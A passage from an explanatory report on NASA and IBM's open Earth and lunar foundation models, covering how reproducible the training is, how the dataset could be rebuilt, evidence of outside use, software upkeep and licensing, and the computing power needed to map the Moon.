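A second pretraining run would not give identical weights, because the program chooses at random which parts of the data to hide. It would still be valuable, because nobody knows how much the lunar scores would change if pretraining were repeated. The published scores appear to come from a single pretrained model, so their spread reflects only random variation in fine-tuning.

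#### Remaking the dataset

The raw images and source maps are also public, in NASA's Planetary Data System and related archives. Most users won't need them unless they want to add new images. For example, the team that runs the orbiter's camera released aligned images of two more sites while Patil and colleagues were writing their paper. SomBench does not include these images, and NASA lists the current dataset as the final version.

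To add those sites, a group would have to repeat every step from calibration to tiling. The paper describes these steps in detail, and the main image-processing packages are public. But without the original tiling program, small differences in alignment or rounding could make the new tiles inconsistent with the old ones.

### Who has used the models

The best-known outside use of the first Earth model is still the prediction of locust breeding grounds in Africa. NASA's account does not name the group behind the predictions or give an accuracy figure, and it is unclear whether anyone used them to control locusts.

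IBM has used the Earth model in Kenya to measure forest mass, track forest cover and estimate how much carbon the land could absorb, which matters for selling carbon credits. It has also used the model to find areas of Baltimore and Johannesburg that are hotter than their surroundings. These applications come from one of the model's builders, and NASA's account gives no error figures for them.

Research papers, such as those on glaciers and rainfall maps, are better evidence of results, but a published experiment doesn't show that people rely on the models.

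Download counts are much larger but are weaker evidence of use, because one person can download a model many times and automated programs can add to the count. Ramachandran said people had downloaded the two Earth models 50,000 to 60,000 times by May 2025, and took this as a sign of extensive use. NASA acknowledges in its article that it is hard to know who is using the models and for what.

Copies of the code are a slightly stronger sign of interest, because people usually make them to change the code or propose a correction, though many never do either. By late August 2025, users had made 94 copies of the first Earth model's fine-tuning examples on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hls-foundation-os*.

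For the Moon, the example closest to practical use is the developers' own image of the SpaceX crater. The model has been public for less than three months, and outside studies usually take longer to appear.

### Upkeep, tools and computing power

Research code often stops working when software it depends on changes. NASA's policy does not require researchers to maintain their software after release or even answer questions about it. In the Ecosyste.ms record, the first Earth model's examples had 33 open issues, which can be bug reports, questions or requests.

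NASA replies that a maintenance rule would burden researchers and that much scientific software serves a single purpose. An open licence also lets users make their own repairs, and the weather project did correct its code after release. A finished dataset needs less upkeep, and test scores from different years remain comparable. But if the tiles contain a mistake, users may have to correct it themselves.

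The Apache 2.0 license reduces the risk of depending on IBM for *TerraTorch*, because others could continue developing it if IBM stopped. The code was originally in IBM's GitHub account, but Ecosyste.ms lists it under TorchGeo, an open-source project for satellite data. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM co-founded, lists TerraTorch as an affiliated project and notes that it also runs other developers' models, such as Satlas and Clay.

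To move the lunar model to another toolkit, users would still have to rewrite the parts of the lunar team's TerraTorch module that they need. The release also relies on Amazon, Hugging Face and GitHub to host its files, which is another reason to keep archived copies.

Computing power is the hardest of these problems to solve. Open weights save users from having to pretrain the model, but they still need processors to fine-tune and run it. NASA offers a shared computing service called Science Cloud, but only to researchers affiliated with the agency, so a university group without that affiliation has to find its own processors.

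The computing a group needs depends mostly on the area it wants to map. At 1 metre per pixel, one input image covers a square 256 metres wide. A landing site 10 kilometres on each side needs about 1,500 images, which one processor can handle. Covering the Moon's 37.9 million square kilometres once would take about 579 million images, 2.5 times as many examples as the main training run processed. Running a trained model takes less computation per image than training it, but a global search for small craters, one of NASA's main goals, would still need a computing cluster or a long time.
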